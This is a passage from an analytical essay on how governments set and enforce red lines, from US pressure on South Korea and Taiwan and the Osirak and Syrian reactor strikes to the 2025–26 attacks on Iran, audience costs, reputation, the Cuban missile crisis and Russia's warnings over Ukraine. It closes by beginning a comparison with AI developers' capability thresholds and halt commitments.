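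This demand had few of the faults described earlier. It concerned one purchase, which the seller could confirm, and South Korea could comply by cancelling a contract. It left other routes to a bomb open, but they would have taken longer, so the United States could expect to have time to notice them.

But Park wanted a bomb because he feared an American withdrawal, so carrying out the threat to withdraw the troops would have given him a stronger reason to build one. Something similar happened soon afterwards. Jimmy Carter promised in his 1976 campaign to withdraw all ground troops and nuclear weapons from South Korea, and in March 1977, as president, he announced that he would. Hersman and Peters report that South Korea restarted its weapons design work and said it would forgo a nuclear arsenal only if Carter changed his mind. It slowed the work in 1978, after he did. Small experiments continued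 until 1982, and in about 2000 South Korean scientists used lasers to enrich a little uranium to 77 percent.

### Taiwan's broken promises

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Its nuclear research institute shared fences and guards with a military laboratory, and in 1973 it started up a reactor of the type India used to make plutonium for its 1974 test. The CIA concluded in 1974 that Taiwan had a small weapons programme.

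In 1976, after an American protest, Taiwan promised that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". The following January, according to the Carnegie Endowment, American and IAEA inspectors found an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond that Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to hide and that could have been used to remove fuel rods. The State Department then went directly to Premier Chiang Ching-kuo to demand that Taiwan shut the reactor down, and gave him a draft of the reply it wanted. Chiang accepted the main demands in April 1977, but in 1978 another inspection team found signs of a secret enrichment programme, and Washington had to press him again.

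The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* notes that Washington was unsure whether Taiwan had really stopped its nuclear weapons programme, even though Taiwan depended on the United States for reactor fuel, weapons and protection from China. American officials threatened to withdraw all three. They also removed as much of the programme as they could, making Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing facilities and return American-supplied plutonium. In 1987 Taiwan tried again. American intelligence discovered the new facilities, and Taiwan agreed to stop after Chiang died in 1988. By then American officers thought Taiwan was one or two years from being able to make a weapon.

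Pakistan, by contrast, kept receiving American aid after it broke its pledge not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. Inspectors could visit Taiwan's reactor but not Pakistan's enrichment plant. The larger difference, though, was probably that the Afghan war gave Washington a reason to overlook Pakistan's nuclear work, and it had no such reason in Taiwan's case.

### Miller's case for sanctions

Nicholas Miller's research suggests that South Korea and Taiwan are unusual. Matthew Fuhrmann, discussing Miller's book in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, reports that American sanctions stopped an existing nuclear weapons programme in only three of 22 cases. The failures included South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea from 2002.

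Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this low rate hides the main effect of sanctions, which is to deter governments from starting a programme. After Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat of sanctions credible, governments that depended on the United States mostly decided not to start one. Those that started one anyway tended to be isolated, determined and hard to hurt, so sanctions against them usually failed.

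An invented example shows how large the hidden effect could be. Suppose that 100 governments want a bomb and 80 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions stops 75 of the 80 from starting a programme. The other five underestimate the threat and start one, as do the 20 governments that don't depend on the United States. The United States then imposes sanctions on all 25 and stops four of them. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed gives a success rate of 16 percent, although the threat and the sanctions together stopped 79 of the 100 governments.

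Miller argues that sanctions can still stop a programme under way if the government underestimated how likely or severe they would be. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before Congress passed the sanctions laws. Iraq, and for a time Iran, faced broader international sanctions than they had expected.

However, the success rate would be just as low if the 75 governments had never wanted a bomb, so Miller also needs evidence that the threat changed behaviour. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller* summarises some of this evidence. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Countries that depend on the United States are also more likely to abstain.

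In the same period, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect (1970) and the main nuclear exporters began to restrict sales of sensitive equipment (mid-1970s). Miller finds a similar pattern after allowing for which countries had ratified the treaty, but Fuhrmann points out that the treaty's existence could also have affected governments that had not ratified it. Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which was restraining its own allies. The South Korean case suggests that exporters mattered too, since Washington's demand would have been much weaker if France had insisted on selling the plant. Miller is probably right that the threat of sanctions deterred some governments, but it is hard to say how many.

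### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* quotes Prime Minister Menachem Begin as saying that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs" and that Israel would have been lost. After the raid, Begin declared that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy later called the Begin Doctrine, so Israel had enforced its general red line before announcing it.

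The United States condemned the Osirak raid but did little to punish Israel. Reagan approved a strategy paper that proposed to "draw the line on punishment" (University of Maryland Digital Archive, *Osirak Air Raid* collection).

*Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer's reassessment of the results using new Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The study calls Iraq's earlier efforts "both directionless and disorganized", as quoted in a USC Dornsife article on the raid. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq intended the reactor to teach its scientists skills they would need later, not to make plutonium for a bomb. After the raid, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

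The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021) quotes a State Department assessment from August 1981, which judged that the bombing had temporarily set Iraq back by limiting its access to materials and technology, but might also have increased its interest in nuclear weapons. The raid helped end Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms, which pushed the work underground. A decade later, the size of the secret programme shocked international inspectors.

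The raid did have some benefit for Israel. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme again, and Braut-Hegghammer accepts that Iraq had to take a slower and harder technical route. Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War, which Saddam started by invading Kuwait, interrupted the work. She thinks it was close, but nobody can know whether the programme would have succeeded.

Braut-Hegghammer's argument depends on what Iraq would have done if the reactor had stayed intact. Some of her evidence comes from Iraqi scientists, who may have had reasons to play down their earlier intentions. But the reactor was a poor source of plutonium, and France had pledged to shut it down if Iraq misused it. On balance, the raid seems to have led Iraq to replace a weak effort that outsiders could watch with a stronger, secret one.

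### The Syrian reactor and other attacks

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, that the Air Force could have destroyed the reactor easily but that an attack without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor in September. Few governments condemned the raid. Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more.

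Syria is not known to have started another reactor since Israel's raid, so the raid is probably the most successful use of force against a nuclear programme. The conditions were unusually good. The reactor was a single building that was not yet operating, and Syria would have needed foreign help to replace it. Israel also didn't publicly admit to the raid until 2018, which may have made it easier for Assad not to retaliate.

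*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the bombs often missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. The evidence on peacetime attacks is thin, as *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) counts only two, Osirak and al-Kibar.

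Kreps and Fuhrmann also point out that attacks have worked best long before a threat was imminent, when they have the least support in international law. A government that waits for a better legal case will probably face a programme that is harder to destroy.

In January 1993, the United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant because Iraq was not fully complying with UN inspections. This is one of the clearest examples of force used as a penalty. Fuhrmann reports that the attack significantly curtailed one of Iraq's enrichment methods. The UN had stated the obligation in advance, and Iraq, which had just lost a war, could do little to retaliate.

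Governments have also planned attacks and called them off. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s, but held back partly because it feared international condemnation. Yet *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps's study of cases from 1941 to 2000, found that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation did little to deter attackers. Their decisions depended more on whether they thought the target might use a bomb. This result seems to conflict with American restraint over North Korea, but few of the targets in that period could have done as much damage as North Korea could do to Seoul.

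In 2011, Braut-Hegghammer offered as a plausible hypothesis that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the nuclear programme is. A country that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that can already make bomb material has the knowledge to rebuild, and officials and scientists who want to. She warned that an attack on Iran could lead it to acquire a bomb sooner. Fuhrmann and Kreps also expected an attack on Iran to achieve less than the earlier raids, because Iran had several sites, perhaps some secret ones, and enough expertise to rebuild without foreign help.

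### The attacks on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had not cooperated fully with inspectors, mainly because it had not adequately explained nuclear work from before 2003. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day. The United States joined the 12-day campaign with large bunker-busting bombs, and Trump said Iran's main nuclear sites were "obliterated" (Reuters, 2025).

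In von Hippel and Mousavian's account, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating talks between the United States and Iran, reported "substantial progress" on 27 February 2026 and said Iran was willing to stop producing highly enriched uranium and dilute its stock. The second war began the next day, when Israel killed Iran's supreme leader and much of its military leadership. American forces joined the bombing that followed. Iran attacked American allies in the Persian Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil.

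By November 2026 the attacks had greatly reduced Iran's enrichment capacity and the information available to inspectors. The details below come mainly from Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) and Stephen's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept*.

| | 12 June 2025 | Mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | Enriching uranium up to 60 percent | Destroyed or badly damaged, apart from the uninspected plant at Isfahan |
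| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | An estimated 440.9 kg | Location and condition unverified |
| Inspectors | Visiting declared enrichment plants | Shut out of every bombed site, but able to visit the Bushehr power plant |
| New plant at Isfahan | Declared, with an inspection due the next day | Never inspected, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is |

The IAEA also doesn't know whether the Isfahan plant contains nuclear material, and Iran has not let it see the design plans. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was targeted in 2025.

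The missing uranium matters because Iran would need few centrifuges to enrich it for bombs. Von Hippel and Mousavian calculate that a single chain of 175 of Iran's most advanced centrifuges could turn the 60 percent stock into material for about ten bombs, producing enough for one every 25 days. If one bomb takes about 115 SWU from that stock, as estimated earlier, the chain would need a capacity of about 1,700 SWU a year, less than 3 percent of what Iran had before the attacks. Bombing could therefore destroy 97 percent of Iran's capacity and still leave the country able to enrich enough uranium for a bomb in less than a month, provided it could recover the stock and had such a chain in working order.

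Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested requests for access might be meant to show how well American weapons had worked. Mohammad Javad Larijani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said Iran might enrich uranium to 90 percent for nuclear propulsion, though this was not an official decision.

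There is no verified evidence that Iran has moved closer to a bomb since the attacks. This is only weak reassurance, because inspectors can't look in the places where they would expect to find such evidence.

### Did the attacks enforce a red line?

In June 2025 Netanyahu justified Israel's attack on Iran by citing alleged Iranian steps towards making a weapon. Trump said the American aim was to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity. He had warned in March that bombing would follow if Iran didn't make a deal, and on the day Israel attacked he wrote that his 60-day deadline had passed. The American strikes therefore had some features of an enforced ultimatum, although talks were still going on.

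The Israeli case is less clear. Iran had not clearly crossed the line in Israel's private warning, and it had passed Netanyahu's 2012 mark more than two years earlier. Von Hippel and Mousavian also cite official American assessments that Iran stopped its weapons programme in 2003 and had not resumed it, which count against Netanyahu's claim about new weapons work. Israel could reply that by the time such work became obvious it would be too late to stop, and that an attacker that doubts it will get clear warning may prefer to strike early. But that argument for preventive war would apply whether or not Iran had crossed a declared line.

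The war of February 2026 is even harder to describe as enforcement. The two governments had said that they would strike again if Iran resumed enrichment, and Iran was not known to have done so. Killing the supreme leader also went well beyond what was needed to stop enrichment. Supporters could reasonably argue that 440.9 kg of unverified uranium was dangerous enough to justify another attack, and that an offer described by a mediator was not a signed agreement. But Iran had shut inspectors out because of the first attack, so the second attack was partly a response to a danger that the first had made worse.

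Critics argue that the attacks gave Iran new reasons to want a bomb. Days after the first attack, Chellaney (2025) warned in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that Israel's policy might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. Von Hippel and Mousavian point to Trump's threat in April 2026 to destroy Iran's "civilization" if it rejected his demands, and say that any country facing such a threat would want its own deterrent. Mousavian once spoke for Iran's nuclear negotiators, so he is not neutral. Still, Israel and the United States attacked Iran twice during negotiations, which must make it harder to persuade Iran that compliance would keep it safe.

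"Inevitable" is too strong, because Iran now has fewer centrifuges and its attacker has shown it will attack again. Israeli planners also recognise some of the dangers of attacking. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, lists sanctions and all-out war among the risks of a strike, and notes that waiting may allow a less drastic solution to appear, as happened with Libya.

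Von Hippel and Mousavian add that Trump has agreed to support enrichment and reprocessing in Saudi Arabia and South Korea while fighting a war over enrichment in Iran. In 1975 the United States threatened South Korea with heavy penalties to keep it from getting a reprocessing plant. A poll in May 2025 found that 76 percent of South Koreans wanted nuclear weapons.

### Enforced and unenforced cases compared

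The ratings in this table are rough judgments. "Early" means that the punisher found the programme well before the target could make a bomb.

| Case | Response | Found early? | Dependence on the punisher | Risk of retaliation | Competing aims | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | US pressure stopped the purchase | Yes | Very high | Very low | Few | Buying a reprocessing plant |
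| Taiwan, 1976–78 | US pressure closed the reactor | Yes | Very high | Very low | Few | Reactor running, secret research |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the reactor | Yes | None | Moderate | Few | Reactor not yet running |
| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Israel bombed it | Yes | None | Moderate | Few for Israel | Reactor not yet running |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Israel and the US bombed it | No | Very low | High | Talks under way | Large stock at 60 percent |
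| Pakistan, 1985–89 | The US kept sending aid | Yes | High | Low | War in Afghanistan | Making bomb material |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | The US traded a strike for disarmament | No | None | Moderate | Staying out of a civil war | Large stock, already in use |
| North Korea, 1994 | The US agreed a freeze | Partly | Very low | Very high | Protecting South Korea | Perhaps one or two bombs |
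| North Korea, 2003 | The US and its partners had stopped fuel oil | No | Very low | Very high | War in Iraq | Plutonium for several more bombs |

Pressure worked where the target depended heavily on the United States and Washington had no stronger reason to overlook the violation. Pakistan shows that dependence alone isn't enough. An AI developer would similarly be easier to stop if it still needed chips or data centres controlled by others who didn't badly want its models.

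Early detection made force more effective, but Osirak shows that even an early strike can strengthen the target's determination. Iran doesn't fit the pattern of the earlier raids because its programme was advanced, spread over several sites and able to survive the loss of any one of them. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack less likely because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war, but the two countries attacked each other directly in 2024. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike North Korea after 2006.

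The table covers only well-known cases, so it leaves out governments that never started a programme and may miss successful threats that are still secret. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan in private, and historians could describe those efforts in detail only after officials declassified the papers decades later. When Burr published the South Korean documents in 2017, the CIA was still withholding the January 1975 study of the programme.

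## Whether an unenforced line weakens later threats

When a government doesn't enforce a red line, critics usually warn that nobody will believe its next threat. This warning combines three claims that need different evidence: that a leader who backs down loses support at home, that the same opponent will try again, and that other opponents elsewhere will become bolder. The earlier calculation about striking North Korea combined all three effects into a single figure, R, the damage from doing nothing. If R is usually small, a government loses little by not enforcing a badly chosen line.

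### The price at home

The theory of audience costs comes from James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Fearon modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader keeps choosing whether to attack, back down or escalate. The longer the public confrontation goes on, the more political damage a leader suffers by backing down. A leader who accepts that risk shows the opponent that the threat is probably serious.

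A public threat can also change what the leader wants to do. Suppose a leader would lose 10 units by fighting and 6 by giving way, and so would give way. If a public threat raises the loss from giving way to 11, fighting becomes the better choice, and an opponent who understands this should concede. But if both leaders make such threats before either understands the other's position, they may fight over something that neither had thought worth a war.

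Survey experiments give the theory some support. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) describes work by Michael Tomz, who asked people to judge leaders in hypothetical crises. Respondents disapproved of leaders who failed to carry out a threat, even after Tomz allowed for their views on the policy itself. They complained of inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence, as the theory predicts. In a similar experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that disapproval fell sharply if the president could point to new information that justified backing down.

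*The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) compared backing down after a threat with all of a president's other options, including war. An empty threat could reduce approval so much that in some circumstances a president would do better politically by fighting a war the country wouldn't win.

Snyder and Borghard doubt that real publics punish leaders for broken threats as survey respondents do. A survey draws attention to the broken threat, which ordinary news coverage may not do. They looked through crises since 1945 and found no clear case of a public that opposed using force before a threat and then punished its leader for not carrying the threat out.

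Snyder and Borghard studied the Iran hostage crisis closely as one of their cases. On 17 April 1980 President Jimmy Carter said that if new sanctions failed, the only next step he could see was "some sort of military action". A week later he launched a rescue mission, which he described as humanitarian, and then abandoned it. By June, 74 percent of Americans rated his handling of the crisis negatively. But they had wanted a tougher policy before he made the threat. In early April, 77 percent called it a big mistake not to have given Iran an ultimatum in the first 72 hours. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that Carter's actions toward Iran didn't match his threats, though they admit pollsters never asked that question.

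Leaders also leave themselves ways out of their threats. They can say that the opponent's act wasn't what they meant, that circumstances have changed, or that a minor step fulfilled the threat, as Obama's administration did when it answered the first sarin attacks with aid to the rebels. Carrying out a threat may also be unpopular. When Bill Clinton threatened to invade Haiti in 1994, only 31 percent of Americans supported the intervention.

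Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon is better evidence for audience costs. Albert Wolf, writing for the Modern War Institute, recounts that Prime Minister Ehud Olmert promised to fight until the armed group Hezbollah released two captured soldiers, disarmed and left southern Lebanon. Olmert didn't achieve this, and the Israeli public overwhelmingly disapproved of his performance. He stayed in office by making deals with other parties but was effectively a lame duck. Israelis might have turned against him over a disappointing war even if he had promised nothing, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the unfulfilled threat. Wolf calls the audience costs limited, and notes that Americans largely approved of Obama's decision not to strike Syria. Leaders probably do lose public support when they don't carry out a threat, but the loss seems small when voters didn't want the fight.

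### What a retreat tells an opponent

Schelling argued that if the United States failed to answer Soviet probes, it would invite bolder ones elsewhere. This assumes that a retreat reveals something lasting about a government's resolve, meaning its willingness to risk war to get what it wants.

Three political scientists looked for evidence of this in historical records and found little:

- Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from American behaviour in less important regions.
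- Jonathan Mercer argued from psychology that leaders explain an adversary's retreat by its circumstances and its firmness by its character. An adversary can then earn a reputation for resolve but not for weakness.
- Daryl Press studied the European crises of the 1930s and the Cold War. He found no sign that Nazi or American leaders predicted what their opponents would do from whether they had backed down before. In his view they weighed present power and interests, and the "blood and wealth" that countries spend on a record of keeping commitments is wasted.

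In *What American Credibility Myth?*, published in War on the Rocks, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reply that the sceptics looked for evidence of reputation in a way that made it hard to find. An opponent judges a government's interests partly by what that government did before. Once leaders have learned from an incident, they have little reason to mention it during a new crisis, so records of crisis meetings may not show its influence.

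Before the 1982 Falklands crisis began, Argentina's foreign minister reasoned from Britain's conduct over Suez in 1956 and over Rhodesia that it would negotiate over a colony rather than fight for it. Britain did fight after Argentina invaded the islands, so past behaviour can influence an opponent and still mislead it.

A numerical example shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose observers think a government is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute, and that a resolute government would enforce a certain line 90 percent of the time and an irresolute one 30 percent. If the government does nothing, their estimate of the chance that it is resolute should fall from 50 to 12.5 percent. If enforcement is so dangerous that even a resolute government would attempt it only 40 percent of the time, and the figure for an irresolute one is still 30 percent, the estimate should fall only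 to about 46 percent.

By this reasoning, American restraint over North Korea in 1994 revealed little, because most governments would have hesitated to risk a war near Seoul. Reagan's treatment of Pakistan revealed more, but mainly that he put Afghanistan ahead of the 5 percent limit.

### Counting later challenges

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also tested the claim statistically, using data on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other. They gave a country a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and let the effect fade by a tenth each year. They controlled for power, distance, alliances, democracy and, in most tests, how often the country got into disputes.

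| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not yielding for ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the opponent it yielded to | About 60 percent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new territorial challenges | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory for ten years, against a victory last year | 50 percent higher |

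Yielding in other kinds of dispute had a much smaller, not quite statistically significant effect on new territorial challenges. A change of leader made no measurable difference, so a new president may face the consequences of a predecessor's retreat.

These results support the claim that the same opponent will try again, and give weaker support to the claim about other opponents. They don't settle either claim, because a country may yield due to a weakness that the data miss, such as a divided government, and that weakness could also attract challengers. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly address this by comparing each pair of countries with itself at other times. They still find the effect, but a temporary weakness could explain both the retreat and the next challenge.

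The absolute risk may also stay low. If a rival had a 1 percent chance of starting a dispute in a given year, doubling that chance raises it to 2 percent. Yielding to another government's demand also isn't quite the same as failing to punish a crossed red line. A government that declines to bomb a distant country over its nuclear programme hasn't given up any territory, and observers may judge it less harshly than one that yielded.

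### Threats that opponents believed

Harvey and Mitton (2016), in *Fighting for Credibility*, trace the effect of reputation through American crises with weaker states. They argue that lessons from Bosnia in 1992–95 shaped what happened in Kosovo in 1999, and that American conduct in Iraq from 1991 to 2003 made the threat against Syria believable in 2013. They also say that Press, Mercer and Hopf refuted a theory no serious scholar holds, that only past behaviour counts. In their own theory, a threat needs a clearly defined limit, a commitment to defend it, the means to do so and evidence of resolve, which comes partly from past actions.

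This is a fair criticism of the sceptics, but Syria is doubtful evidence for the alternative. By Harvey and Mitton's own count, the United States had failed to respond to 11 earlier chemical attacks, and that was the most recent and relevant record Assad had to judge it by. The theory is hard to test if its supporters can cite Iraq when the target gives way and the 11 attacks when it doesn't.

Even a strong reputation may not be enough. A reply to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, drawing on the book *Cheap Threats*, points out that Saddam Hussein did consider America's past conduct before the invasion of 2003. He believed the United States would attack but still resisted. Snyder and Borghard think that Saddam and the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic both preferred fighting and losing to giving in. In such cases the demand is too great, and a better record of enforcement wouldn't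 help.

Public threats may even lead a target to resist or retaliate, as Altman and Powers warned in *When Redlines Fail*, published three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They opposed imposing sanctions in advance and wanted Washington to make clear that sanctions would be as heavy as possible if Russia invaded and as light as possible if it didn't. This is Schelling's point about assurance, since a target that has already been punished has less reason to comply. Earlier statistical studies by Paul Huth and colleagues often found that bullying in past crises, like conciliation, had bad effects later.

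Laboratory evidence is mixed. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had volunteers play a game for rewards in which a defender tries to keep rivals out of its market or territory and can send threats for free. In the early rounds, the threats deterred rivals instead of provoking them. Defenders who had made threats also became more eager to fight, which suggests that a threat can bind the person who makes it even without voters to enforce it. But laboratory players have no national pride at stake, so the experiment can't rule out that governments would respond to threats with defiance.

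### Eleven red lines over Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis offers a closer view of what happens just after a violation. Altman used the crisis as a case study in a 2015 thesis, then examined eleven of its red lines in 2021 using declassified records. The table gives some of the warnings the two governments issued.

| Forbidden act | Stated penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet combat forces in Cuba (Kennedy, 4 September) | "The gravest issues would arise" | About 41,000 Soviet troops went, and Kennedy didn't punish this separately |
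| Offensive missiles in Cuba (Kennedy, 4 September) | The same | The Soviet Union installed them, then withdrew them under a deal |
| An attack on Cuba (Soviet government, 11 September) | War | The United States did not invade |
| Further work on the missile sites (Kennedy, 22 October) | "Further action" | Work continued, and the United States did not bomb the sites |
| Firing a missile from Cuba (Kennedy, 22 October) | Full retaliation against the Soviet Union | It never happened |

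On 16 October, the day he received the photographs of the missile sites, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that he didn't care about missiles in Cuba. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. Hellman (2022) likewise argues in *CMC at 60* that the lines Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, drew in September later limited their options.

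Altman's main finding is that a violation opens a "window of credibility". The violator has just given its opponent a reason to strike and doesn't yet know whether the opponent will, so the violator's fear is greatest soon after the act and fades as time passes without a response. A government that moves quickly can use this fear to bargain, offering not to enforce the line in return for concessions. If it waits, the offer loses its value because the violator no longer expects punishment.

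Altman argues that a violator can consider the risk beforehand and still be frightened by it afterwards. It accepts a period of danger in exchange for what it gains. It may hope that the period will pass quietly, but it may give something up if the other side presses hard enough during it.

The timing in Cuba fits this reasonably well. Slantchev's chronology, *Cuban Crisis*, shows how short the period was. Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles on 22 October, and by 25 October Soviet ships had turned around. On 27 October a Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. Kennedy's advisers had planned to bomb the site responsible if this happened, but he held back. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the president was under strong pressure to return fire. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles the next day.

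Khrushchev's son later said that his father felt events slipping out of his control when the plane was lost, though Khrushchev's own memoirs give the loss less weight. Besides the fear of retaliation, Khrushchev was influenced by Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba and his secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. Altman accepts that this concession helped produce the result.

Obama followed the same pattern when he dropped a threatened strike on Syria in exchange for its declared chemical weapons stockpile. A regulator enforcing an AI trigger might also have the most bargaining power soon after a model passes the threshold, before the developer concludes that nobody will stop it.

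Altman treats this as an amendment to the usual view of credibility, not a refutation. The window concerns belief in a threat during a single crisis, whereas reputation affects how others see a government's threats for years afterwards. A government could bargain well in the weeks after a violation and still have its next warning taken less seriously. An opponent that has come through several such windows unharmed will probably fear the next one less. The evidence also comes from one crisis between nuclear powers, in which the eleven lines influenced one another.

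Altman also argues that governments often do best by stating the demand clearly and leaving the penalty vague. A clear demand leaves fewer gaps to exploit, and a vague penalty lets the government choose a response it finds acceptable. NATO's founding treaty, for example, treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all but lets each member decide what action is necessary. Records of sanctions threats from 1971 to 2000 are consistent with this argument. Of these threats, 74 percent were specific about the demand and only 47 percent about the penalty, and those with specific demands succeeded more often. Obama's warning to Syria was vague about both the demand and the penalty.

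### Russia's warnings over Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia drew red lines that Western governments then crossed. Russian leaders repeatedly hinted at nuclear war if the West interfered, but Western governments sent tanks, then F-16 aircraft and long-range ATACMS missiles, and Ukraine used Western weapons against Russian forces in occupied territory and inside Russia. In November 2022, Ukrainian troops retook the city of Kherson, six weeks after President Vladimir Putin had declared the region part of Russia. About two and a half years into the war, Defense Priorities, an American research group that favours military restraint, acknowledged that Putin's nuclear threats had so far been only sabre-rattling.

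This looks like good evidence that unpunished crossings encourage the same opponent. The weapons arrived in steps, as in salami tactics, and each step that passed without disaster made the next easier to justify. But Press's explanation also fits, because Russia had strong reasons to avoid a war with NATO at every stage, and Western officials could have seen this without studying Russia's earlier bluffs.

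The warnings did have some effect. Western governments took many months to agree to send some of the weapons, and the United States publicly listed things it would not do. No NATO government sent its army to fight Russia. Some of this caution would have existed without any warnings, because nobody wanted a war between nuclear powers. Even so, a line against sending troops can hold after one against sending tanks has collapsed.

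An article in New Kontinent argues that Russia's red lines move because they depend on Putin's judgement of the battlefield, Western intentions and opinion at home, so he might later fight over something he tolerates now. If so, each unpunished crossing shows only that he accepted that step under the conditions at the time. Similarly, in the arithmetic above, inaction reveals little when enforcement would be extremely dangerous.

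In September 2024 Putin warned that Western countries would be at war with Russia if they let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia. The United States allowed it in November. Russia then widened the stated conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. This response fell well short of treating NATO as an enemy at war.

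Putin doesn't seem to have suffered much at home for these unfulfilled warnings. *Autocratic Audience Costs* argues that leaders of non-democracies can also be punished for backing down, if powerful groups dislike the retreat and can coordinate against them. Putin's warnings rarely named a specific penalty, so he could usually deny that he had backed down.

### Whether Syria emboldened others

Assad's behavior roughly fit the statistics. By April 2014, almost eight months after Ghouta, his forces were again making frequent chemical attacks. Nearly all used chlorine, which suggests that he was testing the red line where punishment seemed least likely.

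The wider claim is that Obama's retreat encouraged Russia, Iran and North Korea. In March 2014 Senator John McCain blamed Obama's "feckless" foreign policy for the crisis in Ukraine, where Russia was seizing Crimea. Russia acted six months after Obama called off the strike on Syria but only days after Ukraine's pro-Russian president fell from power, which is a more immediate explanation. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, long before Obama drew the Syrian red line. The United States had never promised to fight for Ukraine. On 28 February 2014 Obama warned only of "costs" for intervention, and sanctions followed.

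Russia's air campaign in Syria, which began in September 2015, is a more plausible result of the unenforced line because it took place in the same country, where Russian leaders had watched the United States avoid using force against Assad. But Assad's battlefield losses that year also gave Russia a pressing reason to intervene.

Iran's conduct suggests that the unenforced line in Syria didn't weaken later American threats. In November 2013, three months after Ghouta, Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium to 20 percent, and it exceeded the limits of the 2015 deal only after the United States had left it. North Korea had carried out its third nuclear test six months before Ghouta and didn't carry out another until January 2016. It flew its first intercontinental missile in July 2017, three months after Trump enforced the Syrian line with missiles.

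These dates make a large effect on Iran or North Korea unlikely, but they can't exclude a smaller one. A government that finds American threats less credible may demand more in negotiations without starting a new crisis, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo could not measure the size of such demands.

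## AI thresholds already met and what followed

AI developers have set capability thresholds for their own models since 2023, and in 2026 some models reached them. A developer that sets a threshold promises to take on a burden itself, rather than threatening someone else as a government does when it draws a red line. Scientists have also proposed limits that nobody has the power to enforce.

### Safeguard thresholds and halt thresholds

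Some thresholds require a developer to add protections, and others require it to stop. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* combined the two, advising companies to set thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one, and be prepared to pause if those protections were not in place. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found similar halting conditions in the developers' policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

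A developer that meets a safeguard threshold, adds the promised protections and releases its model has kept its promise and has not crossed a red line, just as Iran didn't cross one by enriching uranium within the limits of the 2015 deal. A halt threshold is different because continuing as before would break the promise.

| Line | Who declared it | What it prescribes | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
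| "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity | OpenAI | Safeguards before release | OpenAI |
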